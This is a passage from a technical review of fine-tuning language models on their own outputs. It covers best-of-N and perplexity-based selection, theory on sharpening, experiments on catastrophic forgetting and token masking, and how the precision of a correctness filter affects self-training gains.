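Limiting the number of answers doesn't have to change the mix within a question, because a correct answer picked at random still follows q. Picking the answer with the lowest perplexity does change the mix. If the Vieta and quadratic solutions are equally long, the Vieta solution has the lower perplexity, so the quadratic solution enters the data only when no candidate uses Vieta's formulas. With 32 candidates, that happens about once in 200 questions like this one.

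Anil, Ul Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, give a general formula. They work mainly on image generators, but the mathematics is the same. Under any selection rule, the kept answers follow a distribution proportional to m₀(y) times the chance that the rule keeps y. The rule thus acts like a reward equal to the logarithm of that chance, combined with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the three-answer example, different rules give these results:

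| Rule | Vieta | Quadratic formula | KL(kept answers‖original) | Average −log m₀ of a kept answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct answers, or one at random | 60% | 40% | 1.39 | 2.06 |
| One copy of each distinct correct answer, N = 32 | 51% | 49% | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| Lowest perplexity, N = 4 | 70% | 30% | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Lowest perplexity, N = 32 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.87 | 1.90 |

For lowest-perplexity selection, the last two columns move in opposite directions. With 32 candidates, the kept answers are the most predictable in the table, but their distribution is the furthest from the original model's. The difference between the two columns is the entropy of the kept answers, a measure of their variety, which lowest-perplexity selection almost eliminates. A model can therefore start training with a low loss and still change substantially by the end.

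Whether this matters depends on how long training continues. A short run on one answer per question stops well before the model gives that answer every time, and the model may never reach the distribution in the last row. The effect can build up over repeated rounds, because each round samples from a model that already prefers the common method. Experiments have measured such losses of diversity.

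### Sharpening without a correctness filter

The theory so far relies on an outside check, but Huang and colleagues analyze the case without one. The model samples N answers per question and trains on the one to which it assigns the highest log-probability. They call this sharpening, because it concentrates probability on y*, the answer that was already most likely under the model. They define a model as sharpened if it gives y* with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. In practice, a δ just under one half is enough, because greedy decoding then finds y* if it is unique.

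The task is harder when the original model produces y* less often. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient C, the average of 1/m₀(y*) over questions. They prove that the procedure works with N proportional to C/ε, up to a logarithmic factor in δ, and with a number of questions proportional to log|Π|/(δε), where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. If y* has a probability of 1% on every question, C is 100, and limiting failures to a tenth of the questions takes on the order of 1,000 candidates per question. They also prove that if a method can only sample answers and read their probabilities, and uses the same N for every question, it can't do much better in the worst case. Varying N by question reduces the total number of candidates, and reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid the dependence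 on C.

The proof assumes that some model in the available class reproduces the distribution of best-of-N answers exactly, and that training finds the best fit in that class. It also requires that C not be too large, which is doubtful for long texts. If y* has 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.9, the model produces it about once in 38,000 tries. Huang and colleagues call this condition "somewhat stringent" and offer a version in which answers nearly as likely as y* also count.

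Most importantly, the theorem is about likely answers, which may be wrong. In the three-answer example, y* is the sign error, so sharpening would raise its probability from 75% to nearly 100% and reduce accuracy from 25% to nearly zero. Huang and colleagues therefore need evidence that likely answers tend to be right. They found that correct MATH solutions from the small model Phi3.5-Mini had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones, and that picking the most likely of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. Wu and colleagues' method avoids this problem by filtering first and sharpening only among correct answers, but it scores answers per token, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

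### New questions and other tasks

The results on filtering assume that the model can adjust its distribution for each question separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all questions. Many settings of those weights fit the training answers equally well but behave differently on other questions, and the formula for q doesn't distinguish between them. Training on the questions a model has solved may let it solve others on which every candidate had failed, because both depend on the same weights. The coverage formula can't predict how often this happens.

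*ThinkSafe* (2026), which concerns safety training on a model's own answers, distinguishes the filtered target q from the model m that training produces. It defines the fitting error on a question as KL(q‖m), and the identity used above implies that the model's success rate is at least exp(−KL(q‖m)). An error of 0.1 nats would therefore guarantee a success rate of at least 90%. But the fitting error covers all the answers in q, while the training loss covers only the few in the dataset, so a model can memorize those few and still have a large fitting error on the same question.

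Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers unseen questions from the same source as the training questions, but it is too weak to explain practical results. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter has a log|Π| of up to about 89 billion. With δ near one half and ε at one tenth, the theorem requires up to about 1.8 trillion training questions, ignoring a constant factor, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on 213 programming problems.

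There is no guarantee for non-target tasks, because q minimizes divergence only on the questions in the training set. A small change in a model's answers to mathematics problems could in principle accompany a large change in its translations. The link between divergence and forgetting comes from experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues write that they still cannot explain the mechanism.

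## Experiments that change only the training answers

Theory gives no guarantee about non-target tasks, so only experiments can show whether training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting. The most direct experiments keep the model, questions and training procedure fixed and change the answers. Wu and colleagues presented the most detailed set at NeurIPS 2025.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 IT 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on either MBPP or MATH. They trained each model separately on the reference answers, rephrased answers, self-output data, and reference answers with the improbable tokens masked. They then tested each trained model on MBPP, MATH, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and BIRD (writing SQL database queries). The task used for training was the target task, and the other four were non-target tasks.

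The main runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the correction is ΔW = BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is much smaller than both d and k.

Two measures summarize each run. If a is a model's accuracy on a task, then

TI = (a after training − a before) / a before, on the target task

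BWT = the average of the same ratio over the non-target tasks

TI stands for task improvement and BWT for backward transfer. A negative BWT means forgetting. Both are relative changes, so a task with a low starting score can dominate the average. For example, Gemma's BIRD score fell from 13.9% to 5.1% after training on reference code. This drop of 8.8 percentage points counts as −63% in the average.

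For Llama, the MBPP reference programs had the highest average perplexity and the self-output programs the lowest. If less predictable training answers cause more forgetting, the reference programs should cause the most and the self-output programs the least.

### The scores

These are the raw accuracies after training on MBPP, in percent. The last column is BWT, worked out from the raw scores.

| Model | Training answers | MBPP (target) | MATH | GSM8K | ARC | BIRD | BWT |
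|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 IT 2B | None | 51.1 | 28.1 | 58.5 | 74.7 | 13.9 | |
| | Reference | 40.0 | 22.9 | 19.3 | 71.6 | 5.1 | −38.2% |
| | Rephrased | 48.4 | 28.9 | 48.2 | 70.6 | 13.8 | −5.3% |
| | Self-output | 53.4 | 29.2 | 52.4 | 58.5 | 14.0 | −7.0% |
| | Masked reference | 51.1 | 29.8 | 56.4 | 74.8 | 13.8 | +0.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | None | 48.7 | 17.2 | 31.7 | 64.1 | 12.8 | |
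| | Reference | 45.5 | 12.2 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 16.2 | +4.9% |
| | Rephrased | 45.2 | 19.1 | 38.9 | 67.8 | 16.5 | +17.0% |
| | Self-output | 47.1 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 69.0 | 13.8 | −0.9% |
| | Masked reference | 47.9 | 19.0 | 49.1 | 61.0 | 12.4 | +14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 59.3 | 31.4 | 72.6 | 78.2 | 20.5 | |
| | Reference | 57.9 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 59.1 | 17.6 | −34.7% |
| | Rephrased | 54.1 | 30.0 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 19.2 | −3.7% |
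| | Self-output | 61.6 | 33.4 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 20.0 | +3.3% |
| | Masked reference | 61.1 | 32.0 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 20.7 | +1.9% |

After training on MATH, the scores were:

| Model | Training answers | MATH (target) | MBPP | GSM8K | ARC | BIRD | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 IT 2B | Reference | 21.7 | 45.8 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 12.5 | −37.2% |
| | Rephrased | 20.0 | 46.8 | 37.0 | 73.4 | 12.6 | −14.1% |
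| | Self-output | 30.9 | 50.0 | 57.0 | 73.0 | 13.9 | −1.7% |
| | Masked reference | 30.3 | 49.5 | 55.4 | 75.3 | 13.3 | −2.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Reference | 16.7 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 18.5 | −26.1% |
| | Rephrased | 16.5 | 49.7 | 27.1 | 73.6 | 18.0 | +10.7% |
| | Self-output | 19.4 | 46.8 | 24.0 | 73.1 | 14.5 | −0.3% |
| | Masked reference | 18.9 | 46.6 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 11.7 | +7.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reference | 25.8 | 58.7 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 19.4 | −12.6% |
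| | Rephrased | 32.9 | 60.3 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 18.9 | +0.7% |
| | Self-output | 34.4 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 19.9 | +2.1% |
| | Masked reference | 33.4 | 61.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 20.3 | +0.6% |

Some of these figures may be wrong. The summary table lists Llama's TI for self-output data on MBPP as 1.55%, but the value calculated from the raw scores is 4.0%. Gemma's ARC score of 58.45% after self-output training on MBPP is identical to the untrained model's GSM8K score, so it may be a copying error. In a similar run elsewhere in the paper, ARC stayed at 74.2%. Using that score would change the BWT from −7.0% to −1.7%. Another table swaps Llama's GSM8K and ARC scores after reference training on MATH.

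The main pattern holds despite these problems. Reference answers caused far more forgetting than self-output data in five of the six cases. The exception is Mistral on MBPP, where training on reference code raised three of the four non-target scores, while training on self-output data cut the GSM8K score from 31.7% to 22.5%. Mistral also got worse at MBPP itself after training on every kind of answer, including its own.

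Not all of the other models that Wu and colleagues tried showed forgetting either. Training on reference code lowered OLMo 2 7B Instruct's non-target scores by 9.1% on average, but it raised Gemma 2 IT 9B's by 4.7%, compared with 2.6% for masked code. None of the models had over 10 billion parameters.

### How large are the gains on the target task?

In all six cases, models trained on their own outputs did better on the target task than models trained on reference answers. But training on reference answers left every model worse at the task than before, so a developer would do better to skip it. The more useful comparison is between the models trained on their own outputs and the same models before this training.

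Llama's MBPP score rose from 59.3% to 61.6% with self-output data, or from 224 to 233 of the test's 378 problems. This gain could easily be luck, because the standard error of a single score near 60% is about 2.5 points, or nine to ten problems. Gemma also gained nine problems, while Mistral lost six. But in the similar run mentioned above, Gemma ended four problems below the untrained model.

The gains on MATH are more convincing. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points for Llama, 2.8 for Gemma and 2.2 for Mistral. All the MATH scores are multiples of 0.1%, which suggests a test of 1,000 problems and a standard error of about 1.5 points for Llama. No single gain is conclusive, but three in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Masked reference solutions produced slightly smaller gains of 1.7 to 2.2 points.

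The paper gives one accuracy per setting and no spread across repeated runs. It reports the TI of Gemma trained on reference code in three places, as −21.8%, −25.2% and −15.5%, which gives some idea of the noise.

### Lost ability or lost answer format?

The largest loss was in Llama's GSM8K score, which fell from 72.6% to 18.5% after training on 374 reference programs. That is about 710 fewer problems solved out of 1,319, far too many to be noise. Training on a few hundred short Python programs seems unlikely to have erased most of the model's grade-school arithmetic ability.

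Another possible explanation is the scoring method. The GSM8K prompt specifies that the model should end its reasoning with four hash marks and then the number, and the scoring program gives no credit for a correct number without the marks. The reference programs in MBPP are bare code, and the solutions in MATH put the final answer in a box, so neither dataset provides practice with the hash-mark format.

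After training on MATH solutions, Mistral scored zero on GSM8K but still solved 16.7% of the much harder MATH problems. The zero strongly suggests a format problem, because a model that had lost most of its arithmetic would still get a few easy problems right. Mistral was probably losing points to format before training too, since its GSM8K score rose from 31.7% to 49.1% after training on masked Python code, which teaches little about word problems.

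Guessing among ARC's four choices would score about 25%. Gemma scored 29.5% after training on MATH solutions, but 6.0% in the variant that keeps only the tokens a trial copy of the model predicted better after training. Forgetting science can't push a model that far below chance, so most of its answers must have lacked a letter that the scoring program could read.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) had the same problem in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. Their scoring programs required a fixed format, and models trained on other tasks had trouble following it for code, so the researchers dropped programming from their non-target tests. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes a model fine-tuned to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The model tended to answer in the trained form and invent nutritional values even when a query had nothing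 to do with food.

Wu and colleagues found much smaller changes in broader tests. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, training on reference code lowered Llama's score from 73.7% to 68.8%, compared with 73.8% after training with masking. Training on the same reference code raised Gemma's IFEval score from 57.6% to 60.2%, although it cut Gemma's GSM8K score by two thirds. After this training, Gemma still refused about 98% of harmful requests, as it had before.

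Losing a format is a problem for anyone whose software depends on it, but it may be easier to repair than losing the ability to do arithmetic. Rescoring the same GSM8K answers with a program that accepts any final number would show how much of the loss comes from each. Until that is done, the large negative BWT values are best read as an upper limit on lost ability.

### Is low perplexity the cause?

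Wu and colleagues attribute the better retention to self-output data having few high-perplexity tokens. But self-output data also cover fewer of the training problems than reference answers do, and they keep the model's own layout as well as its wording. Masking tests the explanation more cleanly because it uses the reference text for every problem and changes only which tokens count toward the loss.

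The crucial comparison is between masking the most surprising quarter of the tokens, a random quarter and the least surprising quarter. The results for training on MBPP were:

| Tokens masked | Gemma BWT | Gemma TI | Llama BWT | Llama TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −21.8% | −34.7% | −2.2% |
| Highest perplexity | +0.4% | 0.0% | −0.2% | +3.2% |
| Random | −8.6% | −15.6% | −40.4% | −9.8% |
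| Lowest perplexity | −7.9% | −18.7% | −33.0% | −14.7% |

The Llama results fit the explanation, since forgetting disappears only when the surprising tokens are masked. The Gemma results fit less well, because masking the least surprising tokens removed about four fifths of the forgetting even though every surprising token stayed in the loss. Random masking did nearly as well. Perhaps Gemma's collapse on GSM8K and BIRD depends on small details of the training run, so that almost any change can prevent it. On the target task, though, masking the surprising tokens worked best for both models.

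A small share of tokens accounts for much of the damage. For Gemma on MBPP, masking the 6.3% of tokens with a perplexity above 1,000 reduced forgetting from 38.2% to 2.9%, although the target score still fell by 11.4%. For Mistral on MATH, masking the 3.7% of tokens with the highest perplexity raised the GSM8K score from zero to 31.0%, almost exactly the untrained model's score. If the score fell to zero because the model lost the format, those tokens probably include the places where the reference solutions differ from the model's usual layout.

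Another experiment varied correctness and kept the model's own wording. Llama trained on MBPP answers of its own that were all correct, 75% correct or all wrong:

| Share of correct answers | MBPP (target) | GSM8K | ARC | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 59.3 | 72.6 | 78.2 | 20.6 |
| 100% | 60.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 19.9 |
| 75% | 59.3 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 19.9 |
| 0% | 56.1 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 18.8 |

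Training on wrong programs lowered the target score by 4.5 points compared with training on correct ones but barely affected retention, so the benefit for other tasks doesn't come from filtering for correctness. The experiment can't separate the effects of low perplexity and familiar layout, because the wrong answers have both. With Gemma, correctness barely affected even the target score, which was 50.0% with correct answers and 49.7% with wrong ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this dataset was too small, since it could include only problems for which Gemma had written both a right and a wrong answer.

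They also measured how far the weights moved, using the L2 norm of the weight change ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For Llama, the norm was 17.75 with reference answers, 7.31 with rephrased ones, 6.53 with self-output data and 0.55 with masking. The weight changes from reference answers also spread over more independent directions. This fits the idea that surprising text requires larger changes. But the size of the change doesn't reliably predict forgetting. Gemma's weights moved slightly further with rephrased answers (5.78) than with reference answers (5.69), yet the rephrased answers caused about a seventh as much forgetting.

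Tests with regularization, which discourages large or overly specific changes to a model, support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues trained Llama on unmasked reference code with different amounts of weight decay and dropout, then picked runs whose weights moved about as far as with masking. In one run, the weight change had a norm of 0.54 and BWT was −11.2%, compared with 0.55 and +1.9% for masking. Something about the content of the surprising tokens seems to matter in addition to how far the weights move.

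One run with a KL penalty had a reported weight change of zero, yet its target score rose by 2.2%, or five problems. If the weights really didn't change, a gain of five problems on MBPP is within the noise.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, matters as much as the choice of answers. The main experiments used 2 × 10⁻⁵. At 1 × 10⁻⁷, training on reference code reduced Llama's non-target scores by only 1.6% and raised its MBPP score by 1.3%, or three problems. The best masked run gained seven problems, so a developer who tuned the learning rate would see little difference between the two methods. Masking makes the results less sensitive to the learning rate. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, the highest rate tested, the masked run still had a BWT of +1.8%, although its target score fell.

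The form of the weight correction also affects forgetting. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, reduced Llama's forgetting from 34.7% to 1.9% with the same unmasked reference code, but its score on the target task fell by 8.0%, compared with 2.2% under LoRA. Masking improved both measures for Llama under either method. It also reduced Gemma's forgetting from 31.9% to 0.1% when all the weights were trained.

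With surprising tokens masked, training Llama on MATH raised its GSM8K score from 72.6% to 76.9%, and the score was still 76.4% after further training on MBPP. However, masking did not keep the model's answers varied. In a test with four answers to each of 100 MATH questions, training on MBPP roughly doubled self-BLEU, a measure of how much a model's answers overlap, with or without masking.

The experiments are good evidence that a few surprising tokens can trigger large losses at an ordinary learning rate. They don't show that perplexity is the only cause, or that the losses are mainly losses of ability.

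### Masking on a much larger dataset

The clearest contrary result comes from translation. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) compared masking with ten other ways to limit forgetting. They masked a fixed share of the tokens, those with the highest perplexity under the original model, and trained on about a million sentence pairs instead of a few hundred problems. They measured retention by the average score on eight general benchmarks, including GSM8K, IFEval and two programming tests.

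For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training on Spanish and English lowered this average from 66.8 to 55.8, or to 53.0 when a quarter of the tokens were masked. Masking also reduced the improvement in translation. The model's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 86.0 to 87.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 86.5 with masking. The Arabic results were similar, and the general average was 56.0 with masking and 58.5 without it.

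Results differed for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. For Spanish and Arabic, masking preserved 4.1 to 4.5 more points of the general average than ordinary fine-tuning did, but translation quality was somewhat lower. For Amharic, which the model could barely translate at first, masking preserved only 0.5 points, and COMET rose from 45.6 to 65.9 with masking and to 71.5 without it. Masking removed much of what the model had to learn, because the words to which a model assigns low probability are often the ones it needs when it lacks a skill.

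Scholz and colleagues changed the model size, the translation directions and the source of the data between the two sets of experiments, so they can't say why masking helped one model and hurt the other. They suggest that masking is generally weak because it restrains the model only on translation inputs. An older method called elastic weight consolidation did much better, with a general average of 65.1 for the 8B model on Spanish. It estimates from general data which weights matter most for other tasks and penalizes changes to them.

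Their results also show that a model can lose the ability to follow particular instructions. The 8B model initially scored 71.1 on instructions to make a Spanish translation formal, change the grammatical gender or adjust the length. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 32.3, and masking left it at 32.5. Adding 800 general examples and 1,600 examples of such instructions to the training data raised the score to 67.0 when the training prompts matched the test prompts, but only to 33.7 when the wording differed, so a lost response format may not always be easy to repair.

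### Which surprising tokens do the damage?

Masking by perplexity treats all improbable tokens alike, but a token can be improbable for two reasons. The model may put nearly all the probability on a different token, as when it gives "sum" a probability of 0.95 and the reference has "tally". Or it may spread the probability over many tokens, so that each has a small share. Entropy, which measures this spread, is low in the first case and high in the second.

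*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to the first kind of token, which it calls "confident conflicts". These tokens are common in reference answers and rare in a model's own samples. Masking only these tokens nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. The paper argues that they produce very large gradients, while uncertain tokens produce smaller ones.

The difference in gradient size is smaller than this suggests, at least for the scores that the model assigns to each token. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the one in the training answer. The length of the gradient is about 1.37 if the training token has a probability of 0.01 and a rival has 0.95, and about 1.00 if 100 tokens all have a probability of 0.01. The gradient's direction may matter more. A training step lowers the score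 of a single rival sharply if the model is confident in that rival, but lowers many scores slightly if the model is uncertain.

The translation experiments don't support confident conflicts as a general cause. In the Spanish run with the 8B model, fewer than one token per batch was in both the least probable quarter and the lowest-entropy quarter. The model was uncertain at nearly all of the improbable tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning still lowered general benchmark scores by 11 points, so confident conflicts can hardly have caused most of that loss.

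Other 2026 work questions whether training should favor predictable tokens so strongly. *InfoSFT* (2026) argues that weighting tokens by their probability neglects the improbable ones a model needs to learn from, while weighting all tokens equally risks damaging its existing abilities. It gives the most weight to tokens the model predicts with moderate confidence, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting in mathematics, code and reasoning. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues argue that training on a single reference answer leads a model to overfit to inessential wording. They found that several reference answers per question can help, but they select tokens by probability instead because extra answers cost too much.

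### Choosing among answers from several models

A training answer can also be predictable to a model that didn't write it. Wu and colleagues trained Llama on MBPP answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2 IT 27B, and found that forgetting tended to rise with the perplexity of the answers.

This line of work began with Ren, Wu and Liu, who in 2024 trained Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat on up to 1,000 examples per task, with answers written by people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. On algebra problems from MATH, Mistral scored 20.6% after training on human solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's. The difference was larger on GSM8K, where Mistral scored 41.3% before training, 26.4% after training on the human algebra solutions and 55.3% after training on GPT-4's. Llama 2 showed no such benefit, scoring 36.0% on GSM8K after training on the human algebra solutions and 35.0%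 after training on GPT-4's.

GPT-4 is also better at math than either model, and its solutions were about twice as long as the human ones. To test the effect of detail, Ren, Wu and Liu had GPT-4 write even longer step-by-step solutions. Mistral scored only 23.9% on algebra after training on these, so more detail wasn't the explanation.

They then had GPT-4 or Claude write an answer and paraphrase it, and trained each model on either the lower-perplexity or the higher-perplexity versions. Training on the lower-perplexity versions gave better scores in all 12 comparisons. With GPT-4's answers, Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the lower-perplexity versions and 23.1% after training on the higher-perplexity ones. On GSM8K, it scored 60.0% and 54.7%. This is close to an ideal test of wording, but the comparison was apparently between originals and paraphrases, because for Claude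 the scores with the lower-perplexity versions are identical to the scores with its original answers in all six cases. A paraphrase may be worse for reasons other than unfamiliar wording, such as errors introduced in rewriting.

In a further experiment, GPT-4 corrected the mistakes in the weaker model's answers, changing as little of the wording as possible. Mistral scored 31.4% on algebra and 56.2% on GSM8K after training on these corrected answers, compared with 30.2% and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's own answers. Familiar wording therefore seems to make up for much of what a stronger model's writing adds, provided the answers are correct.

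Mistral attempted each question five times, and one correct attempt was picked at random for training. Training on these answers instead of human solutions raised algebra accuracy from 20.6% to 25.7%, but lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 58.6% on ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with human-written explanations. Many of Mistral's correct ECQA answers were based on unsound reasoning.

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, turned the idea into a selection method called GRAPE. It collects answers to each question from several models and keeps the one that the model in training considers most probable. The models in these experiments were base models, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. In one experiment the candidates came from existing public datasets covering about 350,000 instructions, and the scores are averages over tests of mathematics,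 programming, knowledge and instruction following:

| Base model | Least probable answer | Random answer | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

(The original table labels the first column of scores "Highest", apparently by mistake, since the text describes a lowest-probability baseline.)

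The order is the same for all three models, with the number of examples held constant. In a separate experiment on mathematics, code and logic, training on the most probable correct answers also gave higher average scores than training only on answers from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the strongest model in the pool. The averages were 41.5 versus 38.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 56.7 versus 42.9 for Qwen2.5 7B. These experiments measure what a model learns, so they provide little evidence about forgetting.

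Yet a model's own answers, the most predictable source, gave poor results. Zhang, Dai and Peng fine-tuned a base model on solutions from stronger models, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Mistral's average score fell from 32.7 with the original data to 28.4, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 36.8 to 29.4. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety, though errors in the fine-tuned model's solutions could also have contributed. Choosing predictable answers seems to work best when the candidates come from varied and capable sources. A model's own outputs lack that variety, and comparisons with reinforcement learning have found that training on them can still cause forgetting.

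Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of what is familiar to a model. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, point out that repetitive text scores well because each repetition is easy to predict, even if the model would rarely write that way. On ECQA, deliberately redundant answers had a perplexity of 4.94 for Mistral, compared with 5.55 for GPT-4's ordinary answers. Perplexity can also be too high for a good answer, because it measures the probability of one exact wording and ignores other wordings with the same meaning. They define familiarity instead as

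F(ŷ) = Σ s(y, ŷ) · p(y | x), summed over all possible answers y

where ŷ is the candidate and s is its similarity in meaning to y. If s is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, F reduces to the probability of ŷ itself.

Self-aligned perplexity is a substitute for this sum, which is impractical to compute. The prompt includes the model's own answer to a different question and an instruction to follow its style, and the candidate answer's perplexity is then measured as usual. For Mistral on GSM8K, Claude's direct answers had lower ordinary perplexity (1.96) than the step-by-step answers (2.09), but training on the step-by-step answers gave higher accuracy (62.7% compared with 59.2%). Self-aligned perplexity reversed the order, with 2.45 for Claude's direct answers and 2.26 for the step-by-step ones.

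The practical gain was small. Ren, Chen and Liu used the measure to choose a way of generating answers for each of about 17 tasks, based on 50 sample questions. Accuracy averaged over three models was 64.19%, compared with 62.97% for the average method and about 63.5% for always using Claude's direct answers. All the methods gave similar results on tasks where more training data made little difference, and the best and worst were less than two points apart on GSM8K and algebra.

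## Experiments on the correctness filter

An answer in the model's own wording can still be wrong. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama on its own incorrect programs, its scores on other tasks held up but its programming got worse. Every real correctness filter lets some wrong answers into the training set. Experiments from 2026 measure how much those mistakes harm the model, and their results conflict on whether a filter is necessary.

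### Filter precision

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct. The filter accepts a share t of the correct candidates (its true-positive rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Its precision is then

precision = p·t / ( p·t + (1 − p)·f )

Suppose the model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the filter accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are correct and 800 are wrong. The filter accepts 180 of the correct ones and 80 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 180/260, or 69%. Although the filter classifies 90% of candidates correctly, almost a third of the training answers are wrong because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by four to one.

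Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 82%, but accepting every correct candidate would raise it only to 71%. Precision also depends on how hard the question is. The same filter has a precision of 97% where the model is usually right (p = 0.8) and 32% where it is usually wrong (p = 0.05). If the model can't solve a question at all, sampling 32 candidates gives a 97% chance that the filter accepts at least one wrong answer, and sampling more raises that chance.

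All of this depends on what counts as correct, because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, as in the earlier example of two sign errors that cancel out. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a filter that catches such solutions by recomputing every step.

### Games that have to launch

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues studied filter precision most directly in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. In their first task, taken from the GameCraft-Bench benchmark, a model must turn a one-paragraph brief into a complete video game project for the Godot engine. A project contains a configuration file, scenes and scripts, and one broken reference can stop it from running.

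The benchmark normally has GPT-5.5 look at the running game and score it. Zhou and colleagues found these scores easy to inflate, since replacing plain colored rectangles with randomly chosen artwork raised the art score without any change to the code. They used a simpler filter, which starts the project without a display and accepts it if the engine exits normally and reports no errors loading scripts, scenes or other files.

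The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects from ten kinds of game. In each round, the latest model wrote eight projects for each of the 111 briefs. They kept up to two clean projects per brief, added them to the training set and trained a fresh copy of the original model. They tested each model on 25 briefs for horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games, none of which appeared in training.

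| Model | New clean projects added | Candidates that launch cleanly | Briefs with at least one clean project in 32 | Candidates that launch and follow the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 0 | 8.8% | 84% | 5.0% |
| Round 1 | 67 | 13.6% | 88% | 7.4% |
| Round 2 | 123 | 30.9% | 100% | 12.4% |
| Round 3 | 186 | 42.2% | 100% | 14.4% |

Repeating the training with three random seeds gave an average of 43.7% after the third round. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 3.5% to 17.0% over the same three rounds.

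The figures in the last column come from a judging model that read the brief and the code and played no part in training. They rose much more slowly than the launch rate. Of the projects that launched, about 57% followed the brief at the start and about 34% at the end. The filter checked only whether a game launches, and that is mainly what improved. (In the same way, a filter for correct answers doesn't remove harmful traits from the answers it accepts.)

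Much of the improvement was in reliability. On four of the briefs, the first model produced no clean project in 32 attempts. When Zhou and colleagues sampled 512 more attempts, it succeeded on all four, at rates between 0.6% and 4.5%. The round-3 model succeeded on those briefs at rates between 19% and 78%.

To test whether the filter's precision caused the gain, the researchers repeated the first round with a lenient filter that only opened each project and quit, ignoring script errors. It accepted 887 of the 888 candidates, of which 73 would have passed the strict filter. They again selected 67 projects, 54 of which were broken. The resulting model's projects launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% before the round and 13.6% with the strict filter, so the gain disappeared.

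Another control added 67 exact copies of reference projects instead of new ones, and the launch rate fell to 5.6%. The new projects must therefore have contributed something beyond more training on working code. With only eight clean new projects, the model reached 11.3%.

### What a wrong answer costs

The game experiment compares a very good filter with a nearly useless one. To test levels in between, Zhou and colleagues used introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with unit tests. They trained Qwen3-4B briefly on 300 reference solutions, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 test problems. They then had it write programs for 1,500 other problems and built training sets of 1,300 programs each, all for the same problems, that differed in the share of programs passing every test. The gains below are averages over 23 training runs.

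| Precision of the training set | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +7.39 | +7.39 |
| 87.5% | +6.32 | +6.47 |
| 75% | +5.37 | +5.54 |
| 50% | +3.59 | +3.69 |
| 25% | +1.89 | +1.85 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the filter's precision. Zhou and colleagues finished their analysis on 150 test problems before adding the other 320, and the same linear relationship held on the new problems.

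The wrong programs did harm beyond displacing correct ones. In a related experiment, replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Deleting that quarter lowered it by 0.9 points, which is within the noise, and replacing it with copies of the remaining correct programs made no measurable difference.

The gain can't be proportional to precision for every kind of mistake, however. Another comparison used a training set in which every program passed at least half of its tests but failed at least one. This set had zero precision but still raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while a set of fully correct programs raised it by 5.2. A set of failing programs with no minimum number of passed tests lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Models can evidently learn something useful from nearly correct programs. Real test suites that miss a few bugs probably let through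 many programs of this kind, so their errors may reduce the gain less than the table suggests.

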